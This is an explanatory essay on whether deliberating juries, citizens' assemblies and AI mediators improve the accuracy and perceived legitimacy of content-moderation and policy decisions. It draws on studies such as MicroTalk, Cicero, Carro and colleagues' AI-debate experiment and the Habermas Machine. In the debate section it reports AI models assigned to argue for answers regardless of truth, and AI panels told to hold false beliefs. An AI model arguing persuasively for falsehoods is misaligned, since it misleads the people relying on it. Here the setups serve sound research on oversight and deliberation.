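For *MicroTalk*, Drapeau, Chilton and colleagues (2016) chose 20 sentences that paid online workers often got wrong when deciding whether each one implied that a person had lived in a particular place. The official rules are not always obvious. For example, a national politician counts as having lived in the country, but somebody who works in a city does not necessarily count as having lived there.

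In one experiment, 51 workers only gave answers, and 59 per cent of those answers were correct. Another 116 workers also had to justify each answer, then read an argument for the opposite answer and decide whether to change their minds. Their answers were 66 per cent correct before they read anyone else's argument and 71 per cent correct afterwards, so more than half of the 12-point gain over the first group may have come from having to write down a reason. A platform could ask for written reasons even if people voted without discussion.

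The full MicroTalk system, which collects arguments only when they are needed, got 84 per cent of the sentences right. For the same money, a majority vote got 58 per cent right, and a statistical method that gives more weight to workers estimated to be reliable got 64 per cent. The system also kept only workers who wrote relatively complex explanations. This filter hardly affected their initial answers, but it improved their judgement of other people's arguments.

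The majority did no better than the average worker, who was also right 58 per cent of the time, probably because workers' chance of being right varied a great deal between sentences. The jury theorem assumes that every juror has the same chance of being right. Suppose workers are right 85 per cent of the time on 12 easy sentences and 20 per cent of the time on eight misleading ones. Their average accuracy is 59 per cent. A majority of 13 will get nearly all the easy sentences right and nearly all the misleading ones wrong, so it will be right about 60 per cent of the time. A good argument can correct the errors on the misleading sentences, which adding more voters would not do.

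A bad argument can do harm in the same way. In an early version of MicroTalk, almost as many workers abandoned a correct answer as corrected a wrong one. When the researchers wrote the arguments themselves, workers changed their answers 46 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for arguments by other workers, but the share of changes that led to the correct answer was not significantly different.

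MicroTalk's workers could not reply to the arguments they read. *Cicero* (Chen, Bragg and colleagues, 2018) therefore paired workers who disagreed and let them argue in a live chat. On 23 sentences, most of them from the MicroTalk study, accuracy rose by 16.7 percentage points among the 38 workers who chatted and by 6.8 points among 12 workers who read one fixed counterargument. The comparison is slightly uneven because the workers who chatted each saw only seven or eight of the sentences, while the others saw all 23.

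The most dramatic result comes from a word puzzle. In a simple version, a player must choose whichever of "business", "card" and "knot" is related to "suit" or "tie" but not to "corporation" or "speed". The answer is "card", since a business resembles a corporation and a knot is a unit of speed. Twelve workers discussed seven harder puzzles, and their accuracy rose from 66.7 to 98.8 per cent. This task had no comparison group, but the size of the change makes sense. A player who is told that a knot measures speed can see at once that "knot" is wrong, whereas few disputes over harassment have an answer that is so easy to demonstrate.

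### Discussion after a debate

A more recent experiment gives less encouraging results for group discussion. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, asked 507 people factual questions about unfamiliar developments in science and technology. They chose participants so that about half began with a false belief about the general topic. Most participants then read a debate in which two copies of the AI model Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite answers. Others questioned a single copy that argued for one answer, whether or not it was true. Some who read a debate then discussed it, either with two other AI models or in groups of two to four people with a neutral coordinator.

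| What participants did | Correct at first | After the AI arguments | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read a debate alone | 41% | 58% | – |
| Questioned one AI arguing for one answer | 51% | 49% | – |
| Read a debate, then discussed it with other people | 52% | 63% | 62% |
| Read a debate, then discussed it with two AI models | 50% | 54% | 57% |

Reading both sides helped, although only the improvement in the first row was statistically significant. Discussing the debate afterwards added almost nothing. Carro and colleagues also calculated how accurate groups would have been if they had voted straight after reading the debate. A majority vote would have been right 62.5 per cent of the time, and a vote weighted by people's confidence 65 per cent. These figures come from a reanalysis of the same answers and are for groups rather than individuals, so they don't prove that voting is more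 accurate than discussion, but they give no reason to include a discussion.

The results may differ from those in *Cicero* because people in the discussion groups had less to tell one another. Everyone in a group had just read the same debate, which already contained the main arguments for both sides. The workers in *Cicero* had disagreed after thinking alone, and one could often point to a rule that the other had missed. If this explanation is right, a platform could give all its jurors a good written case for each side and let them vote without a meeting.

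Carro and colleagues also ran panels of only AI models, telling some to hold true beliefs and others false ones. In panels of seven copies of the same model, copies in the minority gave up a correct answer 17 per cent of the time but switched from a wrong answer to the correct one only 9 per cent of the time. In panels of seven that mixed different models and assigned them different personal backgrounds, these figures were 11 and 28 per cent, and discussion raised accuracy from 58 to 64 per cent. Requiring consensus reduced the accuracy of a panel of three identical models from 49 to 44 per cent. If an operator simulates a jury with copies of one model, the copies could therefore mostly conform to the majority.

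### Mistakes and differences of opinion

All these experiments used questions with known answers. *Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement* (Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues, 2018) compared the sentences about where people lived with a more subjective task, deciding whether an Amazon review was sarcastic. The researchers put 316 workers in groups of three, each with one member who disagreed with the other two. After two rounds of written discussion, each worker chose one of the two labels or marked the case as "irresolvable", an option that let a group stop without pretending to agree.

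The study supports the earlier finding that discussion can improve accuracy when there is a correct answer. The researchers also examined which disputes ended in agreement, using 308 groups that stayed active. Groups were less likely to agree if their members blamed the dispute on personal taste, a vague definition or contradictory evidence. If every member blamed personal taste, the group's odds of agreeing were about a ninth of those of a similar group in which nobody did. But the workers gave these reasons after the discussion, so some may have called a case subjective because they had failed to agree on it. The type of task made no significant difference once the researchers accounted for the other factors.

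Groups were also less likely to agree when their members contributed equally. Some of the agreement may therefore have come from one talkative person wearing the others down. A platform that judged its panels by how often they reached consensus could reward this.

For sarcasm, or for swearing at politicians, a discussion may be more useful for clarifying the rule than for finding the right label. *Judgment Sieve* (2023) describes a procedure that separates merely ambiguous cases from those on which people really disagree. The cases of real disagreement go to a discussion, where participants explain their criteria and then write a guideline for similar cases. On the imaginary platform, a panel might write that swearing counts as harassment when it is aimed at the politician's family but not when it is aimed at a vote in parliament. Accuracy then has a meaning again, since the platform can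 check whether later decisions follow the guideline, though whether the guideline is good remains a question of values.

### Would the same jury decide the same way twice?

When there is no correct answer to compare against, researchers can test whether a jury treats similar cases alike. Hu and colleagues reconvened the same jurors under new pseudonyms to judge a similar case, and found that juries were as consistent as individuals. Adding up the votes of people who had not deliberated gave less consistent results. The researchers had expected that juries might be inconsistent, because an early remark can send two discussions in different directions.

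According to a summary from the legal publisher JD Supra, the experiment involved 1,403 participants and 259 online trials. Juries repeated their earlier decision about 63 per cent of the time, compared with about 46 per cent for the combined votes of people who had not talked.

However, Hu and colleagues attribute part of this consistency to group polarisation, meaning that discussion strengthened the majority's initial view. The jurors may also have carried over conclusions from their first discussion, since they could remember those even when new pseudonyms hid who the other jurors were.

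Consistency says little about accuracy even where a correct answer exists. Suppose a verdict has two options and the same one is right in both of two similar cases. If a jury is right with probability a each time, independently, then

consistency = a² + (1 − a)²

A jury can be consistent without being accurate. A jury that is right 77 per cent of the time will give matching verdicts in about 65 per cent of cases when it judges the same post twice, but so will a jury that is right only 23 per cent of the time, because it often repeats its mistakes. A jury that removes every post is perfectly consistent, however many of those removals are wrong.

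Inconsistency is more informative about accuracy than consistency is, because if two cases deserve the same verdict and get different ones, one of the verdicts must be wrong. A jury that is consistent in 63 of 100 such pairs has made at least 37 mistakes in 200 verdicts, so its accuracy is at most 81.5 per cent. This limit applies only if the cases in each pair are equivalent, since a small difference between two posts can justify a different outcome.

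Where people disagree about values, consistency is still a matter of fairness. Someone whose post a jury removed has a reasonable complaint if the same jury keeps a nearly identical post the next day. But on most platforms, a different jury would judge the second post. Reconvening the same people doesn't show how much the verdict depends on who serves, and the groups in Buenos Aires came to differ more from one another as the members within each group came to agree. A platform could measure this dependence by sending some cases to two separate juries, and publish how often they disagree.

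### Discussing a case with an AI

An employee who checks a software recommendation alone usually accepts or rejects all of it. In *Towards Human-AI Deliberation*, a study presented at the 2025 CHI conference on human–computer interaction, Ma and Zheng (2024) propose a discussion instead.

Their system breaks a decision into its parts. In graduate admissions, for example, an admissions officer and the AI might each assess an applicant's grades, research experience and references. They then discuss the parts where they disagree, and either can revise its assessment. A language model conducts the conversation, using evidence from a separate model built for the task rather than generating its own. The officer has to form an opinion before deferring to the software, which is similar to Green's recommendation that people make a preliminary decision as a precaution.

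In an exploratory test on graduate admissions, this system improved people's performance more than a conventional assistant that explains its recommendations did. It also did more to improve their "appropriate reliance", which means following the software when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong. Suppose software gives good advice on 80 of 100 applications, and each application has only two possible outcomes. An officer who always follows the advice makes 80 good decisions. One who follows 76 of the 80 good recommendations and rejects 12 of the 20 bad ones makes 88. But an officer who becomes equally suspicious of all advice and rejects half of it at random would average 50.

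The test shows that discussion with software can help people tell good advice from bad, though in admissions "good" can only mean agreement with some reference. The test does not show what happens when the software argues well for a wrong answer. In a study by Carro and colleagues, participants gained nothing from questioning a single AI that defended an assigned answer, true or false. An agency considering such a system could test it by slipping in cases where the agency knows the recommendation is wrong and counting how often staff still overrule the software after talking to it.

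## Do people accept decisions more when other people have deliberated?

A platform might want panels of people to deliberate over disputed posts even if the panels were no more accurate than its software, because users might be more willing to accept a panel's decisions. Researchers have tested this mainly with surveys in which people rate different decision-makers. The results are less favourable to juries of ordinary users than one would expect from democratic theory.

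### Measuring acceptance

The main surveys on content moderation borrow from the political scientist James Gibson, who studies why people accept the rulings of high courts. Pan and colleagues adapted his approach to Facebook. They asked people how far they agreed with five statements about whoever had made a decision:

- They were satisfied with how it had handled the decision.
- It could be trusted.
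- It could be fair and impartial.
- Facebook should keep using it, which measures commitment to the institution.
- It should be the authority on such decisions, which measures its right to decide.

Each of the five answers scored from 1 to 5, so the totals ran from 5 to 25. The answers were closely related (Cronbach's alpha, a measure of how consistent the answers to a set of questions are, was 0.92 out of a possible 1), so people who were satisfied with a decision also tended to think that whoever made it had the right to make it. This consistency makes the total reliable, but it also suggests that people don't separate satisfaction from legitimacy as carefully as philosophers do.

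The most informative ratings come from people who dislike the outcome. A user who wins a dispute has little reason to ask whether the panel was entitled to decide it, and might have been just as happy with a coin toss. Gibson regards an institution as legitimate if people recognise its right to decide even when they disagree with its decisions. When the US Supreme Court settled the disputed 2000 presidential election, its public standing did not measurably fall, although millions had wanted the opposite ruling. Political scientists call this acceptance "losers' consent".

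### Experts, juries and algorithms on Facebook

Pan and colleagues expected juries of users to be rated highest, because a jury is independent of the company and represents its users. They recruited US Facebook users through an online marketplace for small tasks and kept 93 valid responses. Each participant saw four real posts, drawn from a set of nine that had divided people in an earlier survey. The researchers chose at random whether each post stayed up or came down, and attributed one decision each to a paid contractor, an algorithm, a panel of experts and a jury of users. Participants learned only at the end that the decisions weren't real.

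The scale spans 20 points. Expert panels scored 1.81 points above algorithms and 1.68 above juries. Juries and algorithms scored almost the same, 0.13 points apart. Experts also scored 1.02 points above contractors, but in such a small sample that difference could easily be due to chance.

Agreement with the outcome mattered far more than whether experts or an algorithm made the decision. People who fully agreed with a decision rated the decision-maker about 7.4 points higher than people who fully disagreed, which is four times the gap between experts and algorithms. Each step towards agreement on a five-step scale added 1.87 points, and agreement alone explained 27 per cent of the variation in the ratings. The advantage of experts over algorithms was about the same among people who disliked the outcome as among those who liked it.

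This is discouraging for a platform whose users are split over swearing at politicians, because any outcome will lose it more goodwill with one side than a better process could win back. However, participants' comments suggested that the design of a jury might matter. Thirty per cent worried that jurors would impose their own views, and 26 per cent that nobody would vet them properly, but 42 per cent said in some form that groups could be more trustworthy or impartial than single moderators. About half chose the algorithm as the most impartial of the four, but a third chose it as the least trustworthy, often because they thought it could not understand people.

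### What makes a jury more acceptable?

In *Perceived legitimacy of layperson and expert content moderators*, Martel, Berinsky and colleagues (2025) tested which features of a jury people care about. In the summer of 2023 they surveyed 3,000 Americans, matched to the national population. Each person rated 20 hypothetical decision-makers that would judge whether online content deserved the label "harmfully misleading". The researchers told participants to suppose that they disagreed with every decision, so all the ratings measure how people view a decision-maker that has ruled against their opinion.

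The researchers varied who sat on the panel, how many members it had, whether they had passed a test of news knowledge and reasoning, and whether they discussed the content or judged it separately. They used nearly the same five questions as Pan and colleagues but averaged the answers on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 is neutral. The table shows scores for the most basic version of each decision-maker. Its panels all have three members who do not talk to one another, and its jurors have not taken a test.

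| Decision-maker | Average score |
|---|---|
| Experts on the subject, such as health professionals | 4.17 |
| Professional fact-checkers | 4.14 |
| Professional journalists | 3.72 |
| Politically balanced jury | 3.61 |
| Nationally representative jury | 3.45 |
| Jury of the platform's users | 3.15 |
| Computer algorithm | 2.97 |
| Head of the company | 2.79 |
| Coin flip | 2.78 |

The algorithm scored 1.2 points below the subject experts and only 0.2 above a coin flip. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of research on public attitudes, describes a similar dislike of fully automatic decisions in a German experiment by Starke and Lünich. Participants consistently regarded such decisions in public administration as illegitimate, but were more accepting when AI supported human decision-makers. The dislike depends on the subject, since most of the citizens' jurors in Manchester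 and Coventry were happy for unexplained software to diagnose strokes.

Choosing jurors to represent the country added 0.29 points compared with drawing them from the platform's users, and balancing them politically added 0.46. Increasing a jury from three members to 30 also raised ratings, but increasing it from 30 to 3,000 didn't raise them further. A knowledge test raised the ratings of all three kinds of jury.

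Discussion had a modest effect, adding 0.16 points for subject experts and a similar amount for most other panels. But the estimated gain for the basic politically balanced jury was almost zero. Martel and colleagues do not explain this exception. People may expect political opponents to argue without making progress, which would make balance and discussion each less appealing when combined.

These gains largely added up. A nationally representative jury of 30 people who had passed the test and discussed the content scored 4.21, which was 0.77 points more than the basic representative jury and about the same as three subject experts who had not conferred. If discussion contributed about 0.16 of this gain, the larger size and the test together contributed roughly 0.6. So a platform that held discussions but kept its juries small and untested would get only about a fifth of the improvement.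 To give each of its 200 daily referrals a jury of 30, the imaginary platform would need 6,000 jurors a day.

Even the juries rated most legitimate scored only just above neutral, partly because everybody was rating a decision they supposedly disliked. So "as legitimate as experts" is a fairly low standard here.

The averages also hide a partisan difference in how people rated experts. Republicans rated them lower than Democrats did, although both parties gave juries similar ratings. Subject experts were still Republicans' favourites among the basic panels. When juries had all the improvements, Republicans rated them above experts who discussed the content, Democrats still preferred the experts, and Independents rated the two about equally. Martel and colleagues think that Republicans object to who the experts are, not to expertise itself, because a knowledge test generally raised Republicans'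 opinion of a jury.

### Does the deliberation itself make a difference?

Not all other studies of government decisions find that deliberation affects perceived legitimacy. Graham (2026), in *Deliberative, Representative, or Both?*, asked 2,376 people about decisions on 42 policy issues and compared citizens' assemblies with five other sources of advice. An assembly raised perceived legitimacy compared with seeking no advice, but experts and written consultations raised it more. Perceived legitimacy did not differ noticeably between descriptions that emphasised that the assembly deliberated, that it represented the population, or both.

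Graham's result seems to conflict with Martel's, in which both features raised a panel's ratings. This may be because the two experiments presented the features differently. Martel's participants compared panels in a grid that stated whether the jurors would talk, so the difference was easy to notice. People who read about a citizens' assembly may already assume that its members talk and resemble the public, in which case telling them so has no effect. Graham's result is probably closer to what would happen on a platform, where few users would study how a panel works before reacting to its decision.

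Graham also found that advice raised perceived legitimacy most among people who lost, but did not make them any more accepting of the outcome. If the same is true of content moderation, a rise in the five-question score may not lead to fewer appeals or fewer users posting the same thing again.

Taking part has a stronger effect than reading about a panel. In an experiment in Honduras, the political scientist Eric Kramon found that people with no experience of deliberation considered deliberative processes less legitimate than the existing way of making decisions. Those who had deliberated rated them much higher, even if they disagreed with the policy outcome. The National Civic League's *Why Even the “Losers” Embraced the Outcome* reports that members of a real assembly of about 100 people in 2023 also accepted the results even when their side lost. But that assembly discussed electoral reforms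 such as internet voting, which arouse less passion than immigration, and its members were more interested in politics than the general public.

Kramon's finding may explain why juries did well with Fan and Zhang's participants, who had just served on them, and badly with Pan's, who had not. It also limits what a platform can gain from juries. For instance, if a platform used a new panel of five users for each of 200 cases a day, it would need 1,000 jurors a day, or 365,000 a year if nobody served twice. On a platform with 100 million users, more than 99 per cent would not have served on a panel that year.

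Whether a mini-public makes a decision seem more legitimate depends on who sits on it. Germann surveyed 1,308 people for *Mini-publics, lack of representativeness and legitimacy beliefs* and found that involving a mini-public could substantially increase a decision's perceived legitimacy, but not when the group was unrepresentative. Real panels rarely match the population perfectly, because they are small and many people decline the invitation. Preferences also differ between countries. In *Are Democratic Innovations Legitimate to the Broader Public?*, Kramon (2025) found that Ghanaians were most favourable to deliberation between citizens and elites, perhaps because it fitted their understanding of how leaders should answer to the public.

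### From hypothetical panels to real ones

Participants in Martel's survey rated brief descriptions without seeing any posts, verdicts or jurors, so they had nothing else to react to. One described a jury of 3,000 people who discuss the content with each other, and nobody had to explain how such a conversation would work. The gap between experts and algorithms covered 20 per cent of the scale in Martel's survey and 9 per cent in Pan's experiment, where people saw real posts. Differences in the samples and subject matter could account for some of this, but people may also care less about the process once they have a post to be angry about.

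Pan's and Martel's findings on juries are closer than they first appear. Pan's jury consisted of ordinary Facebook users, and the nearest equivalent in Martel's survey scored only 0.2 points above the algorithm.

A survey also cannot show how opinions change as a panel builds up a record. An expert panel that looks neutral in a description will eventually have to rule on a famous politician's account, and may permanently lose the trust of half the public. *Do Voters Trust Deliberative Minipublics?* (Már and Gastil, 2021) surveyed voters in three US states where mini-publics had actually met, and found that on average they were uncertain about these groups or inclined to distrust them. Trust was higher among younger people, poorer people and people of colour.

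*Examining the Impact of Digital Jury Moderation on the Polarization* (Micek and Solovey, 2024) comes closest to testing working juries on social media, with a small experiment on US political communities. Micek and Solovey recruited Reddit users and formed five liberal and five conservative juries of two to five people each. The jurors had six minutes per case to discuss a political post in a chat room and had to agree unanimously before they could punish anyone. Another 24 people then spent two weeks reading a feed that either the juries or Reddit's own moderators had filtered.

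The juries removed only eight posts, while Reddit's moderators had removed 148 from the same collections. However, the juries reviewed only half of those posts. The 31 jurors who completed the process mostly considered it fair and were satisfied with the verdicts. Conservatives were less convinced than liberals that this was a legitimate use of a platform's power, though with so few jurors the difference was not statistically significant. Several jurors wanted clearer rules or more time, and two said they had felt pressured to change their votes.

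Micek and Solovey tested whether jury moderation would make readers less polarised and found no significant overall effect. On one measure, which included how people would feel about a relative marrying someone from the other party, readers of the jury's feed seemed to become slightly less polarised and readers of the moderators' feed slightly more so. This is weak evidence, since most of the apparent benefit of juries came from a group of three conservatives. Readers rated the content of both feeds similarly, and Micek and Solovey conclude that users would find a jury system acceptable. But nothing in the responses indicated that readers knew who had moderated their feed. The experiment therefore suggests that juries need not make a feed noticeably worse, but it can't show that people accept a decision more readily because a jury made it.

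### Hearing from the other side after losing

*AI and Collective Decisions* (2026), by Fulay, Ravi and colleagues, studied losers' consent among 181 Americans, who voted on three proposals about work, including a federal minimum wage of $30 an hour. About half then used an interactive display of people whom an AI had interviewed about their lives and opinions. The display arranged the interviewees by a language model's prediction of how likely they were to support the proposal. These participants had to explore three profiles with different views, and could listen to recordings of the interviewees' voices. The researchers then told all participants that the decision had gone against them, whatever they had voted for.

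The display increased trust in the outcome by 0.71 standard deviations. If trust follows a bell curve, that would lift an average participant above about three quarters of the people who had not used the display. Understanding of how the decision was made rose by 0.77 standard deviations, but willingness to comply rose by only 0.34, and the evidence for that increase was weaker (p = 0.06). Participants' support for the policies did not measurably change, so they gained trust without being persuaded, which is what losers' consent requires. However, the smaller effect on compliance is consistent with Graham's result.

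The AI had interviewed some of the participants for 45 minutes a week earlier. The interview made them feel more heard, by 0.51 standard deviations, but it greatly weakened the effect of the display, which raised their trust by only about 0.18. Fulay and colleagues suggest that these participants had invested more in the process and so reacted worse when it went against them. This matters for platforms because a user who has spent an evening writing an appeal has also invested in the process.

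The display let participants hear the reasons and experiences behind opposing views, but it was not deliberation because they could not answer the people they heard. A platform could also supply those reasons and experiences by publishing a panel's arguments with its verdict. In follow-up interviews, people asked for this, and one complained that "because the majority of people supported this" was not a reason.

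The researchers had fixed every result in advance and chose which profiles to display so that the crowd's predicted support would match the result. Each participant saw a crowd that leaned against their own view of the higher minimum wage. This was a sensible way to study losing, but it means that trust rose in a process where participants' votes could not affect the outcome. One participant who had not seen the display correctly suspected that the process was rigged.

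### Acceptance without authority

A company could do the same thing deliberately by convening a representative panel, publishing moving accounts of the discussion, scoring well on all five survey questions and then doing what it had always planned. Sloane and colleagues (2020), in *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, call such practices "participation-washing". They distinguish participation as work, as consultation and as justice, and *Participation in the age of foundation models* (2024) gives examples of each. Participation is work when a company trains a system on people's data without asking or paying them. A one-off focus group about users' preferences is consultation. Participation as justice means a lasting relationship in which communities help decide whether and how to build the system.

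According to *Power to the People?*, large American corporations involved office workers in designing office technology in the 1970s and 1980s. This improved the products and was meant to save time and money, but it was very unlikely to give the workers any power. Public participation in writing constitutions may be similar. Hirschl and Hudson note in *A Fair Process Matters* that it has had little effect on what constitutions contain, although people value it largely because it is supposed to give the public a sense of ownership.

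If people can so easily accept a decision that deliberation did not influence, their acceptance cannot establish that the decision is normatively legitimate. Stone and Mittelstadt made this point about automated systems that people trust out of habit, and it applies equally to panels.

Acceptance is still valuable in its own right, because even a decision-maker with every right to decide needs people to go along with its decisions. Advice can also change what a company does without binding it, as the Oversight Board's opinion on the word "shaheed" did. And the features that raised ratings in Martel's survey, such as representative membership, knowledge and discussion, are mostly ones that a democratic theorist would recommend anyway, so people who respond to them are not simply being fooled.

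This reply works only if what the public hears about the panel is true. Fulay's participants could not check whether their votes counted, and users of a platform usually can't either. A company that misleads users also takes a risk, because a panel that raises expectations and then changes nothing could leave them more resentful than if the company had never asked. Germann, Marien and Muradova (2022), in *Scaling Up?*, point out that earlier research had overlooked the damage a mini-public might do if officials ignore its recommendations.

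One way to tell whether a panel influences a company's decisions is to look at the cases where the two initially disagreed. Suppose a panel makes 50 recommendations and the company adopts 42 of them, or 84 per cent. If the company had already planned to do 40 of the 42, the panel changed its mind on only two of the ten questions where they disagreed. To make this visible, the company could give its preferred answers to an outside auditor before the panel reports, and the auditor could publish the comparison afterwards.

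The comparison would still leave out questions that the company never asks. Taobao let users vote on rules, but not on the penalties it imposed on sellers. To transfer real power, the company would therefore have to let the panel choose some of its own questions, including whether the company should use software for a particular decision at all. Like a platform council, the panel would need the company's data and an independent budget. Its decisions would also have to take effect by default, so that the company could not block them by delaying or staying silent. A law or an enforceable contract would have to prevent the company from taking the power back after a ruling it disliked.

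Users would not have to decide every case themselves. The surveys suggest that many people would rather leave misinformation to experts, so a representative panel could appoint the experts, set their terms and dismiss them if they did badly. The experts would then get their authority from the platform's users instead of its owners.

But 30 people with binding powers over millions would also need to answer to somebody. Már and Gastil cite the Canadian citizens' assemblies on electoral reform, which had unusual power for mini-publics but failed because the public would not follow their guidance. That outcome was arguably democratic, because the people who would have had to live under the new system could reject it. Users who never served on a platform's panel should have a similar option, such as a petition that forces a second panel to reconsider the rule.

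## What does deliberation cost, and can AI make it cheaper?

Some of the clearest public figures on the cost of deliberation come from Ireland. Echo Live's *Citizens' assemblies cost taxpayers over €6.8 million, new figures reveal* (2025) covers five national assemblies over nine years, an average of about €1.4 million each. The assembly on drug use met six times and cost €1.6 million. The Kildare Nationalist, which ran the same story, reports that the assembly on gender equality, with 99 randomly chosen members, cost over €1.5 million. The money pays for facilitators, note-takers, venues, streaming, press officers and a research firm to select the members.

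Assemblies can go over budget. The government estimated that an earlier assembly, whose topics included abortion, would cost €600,000 in total, but the assembly had spent €651,144 after five of its nine meetings, according to The Irish Times' *Citizens’ Assembly costs run over initial estimates*. Attendees claimed a little over €100 each per meeting in expenses. If all 99 members attended every meeting, their expenses were roughly 8 per cent of the spending, so nearly all the money went on organising the meetings.

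Members mainly contribute their time. G1000 (2019), a Belgian organisation that promotes citizen deliberation, reports that the Irish assembly's work on climate change took 26 hours of meetings, or about 2,600 hours in total for 99 people, not counting reading and preparation. Results can also take a long time. SDG16+ describes members meeting on about 12 weekends over 18 months to cover several topics. In the United States, public consultation on how to allocate donated kidneys produced a new algorithm that doctors and patients praised, but took 20 years.

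### Four budgets for one platform

The nearest real price for an individual case is Appeals Centre Europe's €95 per dispute, which does not have to cover any discussion among reviewers. The €20 per case in the running example is therefore optimistic. If five people each spend 15 minutes on a post, €20 comes to €16 per hour of their time, with nothing left for supervision or software.

The table applies these figures to the imaginary platform with 10,000 disputes a day. It assumes that an unpaid jury would spend as long on each case as a paid panel, and that an assembly would cost the platform as much as Ireland spent on its assembly on gender equality.

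| Design | Cases people decide per day | Money per day | Money per year | People's time per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paid panels, 8% of cases | 800 | €16,000 | €5.8 million | 365,000 hours |
| Paid panels, 1% of cases | 100 | €2,000 | €0.7 million | 46,000 hours |
| Unpaid user juries, 8% of cases | 800 | no wages | no wages | 365,000 hours |
| One assembly a year, which rewrites the rule | none | €4,100 | €1.5 million | 2,600 hours |

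At Appeals Centre Europe's price, referring 8 per cent of cases would cost €76,000 a day, or nearly €28 million a year.

The platform's accounts leave out the unpaid jurors' time, so the jury looks free. Users would spend 1,000 hours a day on it, which would cost €16,000 at the panel's wage. Taobao's jurors gave their time willingly, but they could finish a case quickly because they never discussed it.

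An assembly costs about as much as referring 205 cases a day, or 2 per cent of the total. Spread over the 3.65 million cases that its rule would govern in a year, that is a cheap 41 cents a case. An assembly can decide that swearing at a politician is not harassment, but unlike a referral, it can't catch an error in a particular case, such as the classifier mistaking a song lyric for a threat. The price excludes the engineers who turn the assembly's report into a working rule. If the assembly takes six months, the platform will decide about 1.8 million cases under the old rule in the meantime.

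A platform could hold the assembly and also refer 1 per cent of cases to paid panels. Together these would cost about €2.2 million a year, well under half the price of referring 8 per cent.

### Fishkin's trilemma

The political scientist James Fishkin, who devised the Deliberative Poll, argues that three democratic goals conflict: political equality (everyone's voice counts the same), mass participation, and deliberation. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) explains what familiar institutions give up. A large-scale vote is equal and open to everyone, but voters need not think or talk about the question. An online forum lets many people argue, but organised groups can dominate it. A Deliberative Poll combines equality with careful discussion but has room for only a few hundred people.

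Paid panels don't allow mass participation. Even if referrals rise from 1 to 8 per cent, 800 panels of five have only 4,000 seats a day, enough for one in 25,000 users on a platform with 100 million. If the operator appoints experts instead of drawing members by lot, the panels lack equality as well. The annual assembly doesn't allow mass participation either, since it has only 99 seats, but a lottery can give every user the same chance of getting one.

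A silent user jury like Taobao's sacrifices deliberation, and it also loses some equality if a few very active jurors cast most of the votes, as they did on Taobao. Letting jurors talk would restore some deliberation, but fewer people would have time to serve, and the most confident would probably do most of the talking.

More money would not remove the conflict, because the scarcest resource is people's attention. If all 100 million users spent as long in meetings as the Irish members did on climate change, they would spend a total of 2.6 billion hours. To make deliberation more efficient, a technology has to save some of that attention or get more out of it.

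Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *Position*, argue that AI can help with three tasks that become expensive as a group grows: prompting people to reflect before they post, summarising what thousands of them have written, and keeping the discussion civil. Software can do these tasks for each additional participant at very little cost, and they cite estimates that the price of running a model of a given quality falls roughly tenfold each year. But they think understanding other people's views and reconsidering one's own can't be hurried without losing what makes deliberation valuable. If they are right, AI will reduce organisers' expenses much more than the time participants need to spend.

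### The Habermas Machine

The best-known attempt to automate part of a deliberation is the Habermas Machine, which researchers at Google DeepMind named after the philosopher. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested it in experiments with 5,734 people in the UK. It acts as a mediator who meets each person privately and then proposes a text that all of them might accept:

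1. About five people each write a short opinion, with reasons, on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model drafts many possible group statements.
3. A second model, trained on earlier participants' rankings, predicts how each member would rank the drafts.
4. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings and selects the drafts that the group will see.
5. The members rank these drafts and privately criticise the winner.
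6. The machine writes new drafts in response to the criticisms, and the members rank those.

The voting rule, the Schulze method, compares the drafts in pairs. It can find a winner even when the group's preferences are circular, as in Condorcet's paradox, and nearly identical drafts cannot split the vote.

To compare the machine with people, the researchers formed 75 groups of six, trained one member of each as the mediator, and offered that person a bonus for writing statements the group preferred. The groups preferred the machine's statement 56 per cent of the time and the human's 44 per cent. This is a modest lead over amateurs, and a professional might have done better. Outside readers rated the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but their ratings of how fairly the statements summarised the group's opinions did not differ significantly between machine and human.

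The process also brought people's views closer together. Agreement rose by about eight points on average, measured as the gap between the shares of a group on each side, so a group that splits 80 to 20 scores 60 points. In one set of groups, the share that were unanimous rose from 23 to 39 per cent. Agreement did not change among 372 people who only read and rated each other's opinions. But none of the groups held an ordinary conversation, so the experiments don't show that the machine works better than talking.

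A mediator that looks for agreement might simply write what the majority wants. To check, Tessler and colleagues measured how close each statement was to the majority's and the minority's opinions. Minorities made up 29 per cent of each group on average. Their opinions had a weight of 29 per cent in the first statements, which rose to 36 per cent after the criticisms. People's own views still moved towards the majority more often than away from it.

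The imaginary platform would save less than these results suggest. The machine writes a statement in seconds, while a human mediator needs several minutes, but the whole procedure takes about 15 minutes per question. Five people therefore spend a combined hour and a quarter on it, the same as the panels in the table. If each of the 800 daily panels would otherwise need a facilitator for 15 minutes at €16 an hour, the machine would save €3,200 a day but none of the members' time.

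It might save more in an assembly, where facilitation is a larger share of the cost. In 2023 the researchers held a virtual citizens' assembly in which 200 people, chosen to resemble the UK population, discussed nine questions in three one-hour sessions. Support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39 to 51 per cent, while opinions on Brexit did not change. The members gave 600 hours in total, less than a quarter of the time the Irish assembly spent on climate change. But much of the time saved came from leaving out the stage in which members learn about the subject. They heard no expert witnesses and had about 20 minutes for each question.

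The machine could be more useful for larger groups. In their later paper, Tessler and colleagues suggest dividing 1,000 residents into 100 tables of ten. The machine would write a statement for each table, combine those statements in groups of ten, and then combine the ten results into one. Residents could check the text at every stage for views that nobody had expressed, which would be much easier than checking a single summary of 1,000 opinions. Nobody had tested this when they proposed it, and they warn that a statement acceptable to very large numbers of people may be bland.

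AI can also join a discussion without writing its conclusion. *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* (2025) found that adding a bot widened the range of arguments, even when people knew it was AI. Such a bot could help prevent group polarisation on a panel whose members all start with the same view.

### Agents that deliberate for absent users

To save the participants' time as well, software would have to take part in their place. Habermolt, a public website, lets people send AI agents to deliberate for them. *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) reports on the site's first 140 deliberations, which involved 159 agents.

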